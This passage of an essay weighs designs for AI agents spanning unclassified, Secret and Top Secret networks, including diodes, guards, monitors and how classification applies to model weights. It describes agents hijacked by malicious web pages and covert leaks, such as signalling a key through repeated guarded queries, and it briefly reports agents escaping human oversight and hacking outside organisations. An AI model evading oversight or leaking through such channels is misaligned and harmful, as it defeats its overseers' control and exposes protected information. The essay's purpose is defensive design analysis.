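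Both accounts are probably right, because they seem to use the word "agent" differently. The ChatGPT version on the portal offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are saved chatbots with their own instructions and documents. Staff can set one up for a repeated task such as filling in travel forms, and the department may count similar assistants as agents. The official, by contrast, complained that other software could not call the portal's models and that the models could not work inside an email inbox. An assistant that answers only in its own window raises few questions of information flow. Working in an inbox raises more, because the assistant reads strangers' messages and can write to other people.

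The same official estimated getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, but it suggests how much time users can lose when they are given a restricted copy of a model.

Army Cyber Command has agents that act more independently. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force, formed in April, that trains them for jobs such as network analyst. The agents practise in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before working in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. People check their work and retrain them between tasks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had so far strayed and that the command relaxes its limits as the agents learn. This record covers only a few months of narrow jobs. Neither this account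 nor the reports on GenAI.mil describe an agent that works at several classification levels.

### Why the networks stayed separate

Agencies chose separate networks over multilevel secure systems largely because hardware became cheap. In 1970 the Air Force wanted to share mainframes between classification levels, but later agencies could buy a computer for each level and run each network system-high. American defense and intelligence agencies now use separate networks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work, known as NIPRNet, SIPRNet and JWICS. Ordinary commercial software can run on each of them, because a program that mixes up two files on a Secret network still shows them only to people with a Secret clearance. Only the links between networks need special assurance, and they are much smaller than an operating system.

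The simplest link is a data diode, which carries data in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a transmitter on the lower network and only a receiver on the higher one, so a software fault can't cause data to flow back. However, the sender can't find out whether a message arrived, which was also a problem in SIGMA. Operators can send everything several times, but that uses capacity and still doesn't guarantee delivery.

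The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump was designed to make one-way transfer reliable. *Multilevel Security* describes it as a device that sits between a low system and a high one:

1. The low system sends a message, and the Pump stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump passes the message to the high system.
3. The Pump sends the low system an acknowledgement, after a partly random delay.

If the high system acknowledged messages directly, a Trojan horse there could answer quickly to signal a 1 and slowly to signal a 0. With the Pump's buffer, the low system doesn't have to wait for each answer from the high system, and the random delay makes any remaining timing signal harder to read. The Pump therefore slows this covert channel but does not close it.

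Other designs kept the systems separate but let one person use them from a single desk. Australia's Starlight used a small piece of trusted hardware to switch a keyboard and mouse between a high system and a low one, and needed no trusted software. From about 2005, builders could also run several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer, on one PC. *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a low database and a high database in separate copies of Windows, with a pump that constantly copies data from low to high. This saves hardware, but the software that divides the machine has to be trusted, and the shared processor and memory leave covert channels.

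The argument that hardware is cheap enough to duplicate may be weaker for language models, because the chips that run them are expensive. Suppose three networks each need 100 servers at their busiest hour, but never more than 180 between them at once. If each network has its own servers, they need 300 in total, and at least 120 are always idle. An operator could move servers between levels by wiping them each time, but would have to be sure that nothing survived the wipe.

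So far, companies are paying for the duplication. In June, Amazon launched a cloud for defense contractors' Secret work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). A month later, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) described a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for intelligence work.

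Extra copies also have a military use. Defense One (2026) quotes the argument that a model 85% as capable as GPT-5, running on a poor connection near the front, is more useful than GPT-5 in a data centre that troops can't reach. Data centres are also targets, and Iran has aimed at an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

### Four designs for one task

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the enemy can still land at the northern port on Thursday. She needs the public sea forecast, the Secret positions of patrol ships and a Top Secret intercept. If the sea will be too rough on Thursday, she will also want to check Friday.

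With **separate copies**, an agent on each network answers its part of the question. The analyst carries the two lower answers up to the Top Secret network, on a disc or by retyping them, and combines all three there. This requires trusting the analyst and whoever checks the disc, but no software between the networks. If a malicious web page takes over the Unclassified agent, the attacker reaches only the Unclassified network. However, this approach requires a model on every network and a lot of the analyst's time, and she isn't notified if the forecast changes after she copies it.

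With **one-way feeds**, a single agent at Top Secret reads copies of the lower networks' data that arrive through diodes. The diodes protect secrecy very well, but they don't protect integrity, since a malicious page travels up as easily as a forecast. If such a page hijacked the agent, the agent could ruin the assessment and read anything the analyst is allowed to read, but it couldn't send secrets out unless somebody released its work.

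The copies may also be old. If a batch leaves every six hours and takes half an hour to check, the agent's forecast is between half an hour and six and a half hours old, or three and a half hours on average. A continuous feed can cut the delay to seconds, but only for data that someone selected in advance. The agent can't request anything the feed leaves out, such as Friday's forecast when the feed covers only Thursday.

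With **linked agents**, each network has its own agent, and guards pass messages between them. The Top Secret agent can ask the Unclassified one for the latest forecast for Friday, but each question releases information to a lower level. Even if the guard accepts only a fixed form like the one for landing warnings, a hijacked agent that asked one question a minute could leak a 256-bit key in 22 minutes. A daily limit on questions or human approval would prevent this but slow the work. Linking the networks also brings back the cascade problem.

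Designers can avoid many of these questions by having the lower agent send reports on a fixed schedule. If the Unclassified agent sends up a two-week forecast for the entire coast every hour, the Top Secret agent doesn't need to reveal which port or day interests it, and information for that part of the task flows only upward.

A **cross-domain agent** connects to all three networks, and a monitor tracks its context label. This design needs the fewest servers and seems to give the freshest data. But once the agent has read the intercept, its context label is Top Secret, and it is not allowed to send even a request for a forecast to a lower network. Of the six orders in which it could consult the three networks, only one, from Unclassified up to Top Secret, avoids sending a request down. Even in that order, if the intercept gives the agent a reason to ask about Friday, it can't go back and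 query the lower networks.

A cross-domain agent that obeys Bell-LaPadula therefore gets one upward pass through the networks with live data. After that, it has no advantage over an agent with one-way feeds. To ask further questions of lower networks, it needs a trusted subject to release them. This in effect puts the linked design's guards inside one system.

| Design | Trusted parts | What an attacker gains by hijacking the agent | Duplication | Delay and stale data |
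|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | People who carry data between networks | Access to one network | A model on every network | Hours; copied answers go out of date |
| One-way feeds | Diodes | Access to everything the Top Secret agent may read, with no direct way out | Copies of lower data at Top Secret | Seconds to hours; no follow-up questions |
| Linked agents | Guards and their rules | Access to one network, and whatever fits through the guards | A model on every network | Seconds if a program checks requests, longer if a person does |
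| Cross-domain agent | The monitor, the labels and servers that hold every level | Little if the monitor works; access to all three networks if it fails | Least | Live data until the agent reads something more secret |

An engineer can inspect a data diode in an afternoon, but a cross-domain agent has far more parts that must be trusted. A proof of its monitor would also have to cover the network connections and the server that runs the model, because that server processes text from every level. The rules that accompanied the Orange Book would have forbidden such a system.

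### What happens to the weights

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so the flow rules apply to it as to any other file. If a company trains a model on public text, an agency can copy it up to the Secret and Top Secret networks without breaking Bell-LaPadula. Every network then has the same model and any flaw that somebody planted in it. Biba's rules concern whether the company's original is sound, and a digital signature can show only that the copy matches it.

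Training on classified documents changes the label. If engineers start with weights w and train them further on documents d₁, …, dₙ, the new weights w′ have the label

λ(w′) = λ(w) ⊕ λ(d₁) ⊕ … ⊕ λ(dₙ)

One Secret document among a million public ones makes the whole file Secret. If the documents come from several compartments, a user needs clearance for every compartment before asking the model anything.

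The main objection to training a model on secrets is that it could reveal them to users who aren't authorised to see them. In German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the software company Unstructured, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks such a model for the real names of American spies in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he says. German adds that the right prompt could draw out any confidential file the model had seen in training. This is probably too strong, because models memorise only part of their training data. But nobody can reliably list which part, so the model's classification label has to cover all of it.

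Moving a model trained on Secret documents to a lower network would require someone to downgrade it. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a 200-gigabyte file that no release officer can read. The officer could question the model instead, but 10,000 harmless answers would not show that the next one was harmless. Deleting the Secret documents after training wouldn't lower the model's label. Training an Unclassified model on the Secret model's answers wouldn't avoid the problem either, because those answers are also Secret.

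In 2026 the Pentagon was nevertheless discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments, according to The Decoder, which cites MIT Technology Review. Until then, models had been allowed to read such data but not to learn from it. The Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests with unclassified data would come first. The training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The argument for the plan, Engadget reports, is that a model trained on secret records could give better answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard about.

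These precautions would keep the data from outsiders, but the government would still have to decide who inside it may use the finished model. On a Secret network with no compartments, anyone with an account might be allowed to use it. At Top Secret, where compartments matter most, very few people might be cleared for all the training data.

The usual alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model look up information. In the systems German describes, software searches a library of documents that the analyst is cleared to read and gives the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers. The Iraq analyst's library holds no classified documents about China, so the model has none to reveal. Such systems are often set to delete the questions and answers when the session ends. Most of the people who praise this method in the article sell it, but it fits the flow rules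 well because it puts the classified material in the context, where a monitor can label it and a program can delete it.

The method still requires hardware at each level, because the server processes the classified passages, but it makes models easier to replace. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could give a new model the same documents. If Claude had learned the secrets in training, the department would have had to train its successor on them too. Michael told Vincent that the leading model changes every month, or even every week, so the department would have to repeat this training often.

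If an agency does need to train the model, engineers can store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Each compartment could have its own adapter, which the system would load only for people cleared for that compartment. For an analyst cleared for three compartments, the system would need to load three adapters together or use a fourth trained on all three sets of documents.

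### Is a cross-domain agent worth the risk?

The best reason to want a cross-domain agent is that intelligence work depends on combining sources. An intercept may mean little until somebody compares it with ship positions and a tide table. People who do this by hand move between terminals and carry files between networks on discs, which is slow, and each transfer risks bringing along the wrong file or a virus. Commanders also want answers faster than people can move the files. Tucker's targeting tool, for example, is supposed to offer options within seconds.

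Most of these benefits don't require an agent that spans the networks. A Top Secret agent with good feeds can combine all three sources, and a continuous feed delivers new data in seconds without anybody carrying a disc. A cross-domain agent can also send new queries to the lower networks and make changes there, such as revising a Secret patrol order or an Unclassified delivery schedule. Both are useful because they send information down, which Bell-LaPadula forbids, so they need the same careful release whether one agent does the work or three.

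The case against a single agent working across networks is the severity of a failure. Such an agent reads both web pages that anyone can write and reports that only a few people may see, and only the monitor separates them. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) worried that vulnerable agents would give enemies more to attack. The official was talking about agents that defend networks, but the worry applies more strongly to an agent that connects them. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents* also notes incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. An agent on a network with no outward connection could not hack outside organisations.

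Giving each network its own model duplicates work, and the duplication will grow. If the Pentagon wants models from three companies on three networks, it has nine installations to keep up to date, and the classified ones may lag behind. But these problems are predictable, and money can reduce them. Nobody can put an upper limit on the damage that a path from the Top Secret network to the internet could cause.

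For tasks that run from Unclassified to Top Secret, it is better to put a separate model on each network, send data continuously to the higher networks, and limit requests to the lower ones to a few fixed forms. An analyst's agent would then already have Friday's forecast when she asked for it.

Labeled contexts are more useful within a single network than across networks. Few people on a Top Secret network are cleared for every compartment, and no agency can build a separate network for each combination. A monitor could keep compartments apart while agents shared the same servers and weights. If the monitor failed, a report might reach a colleague who wasn't cleared for one of its compartments, which is serious but much less so than a leak to the public. The Air Force Data Services Center accepted a similar risk with Multics.
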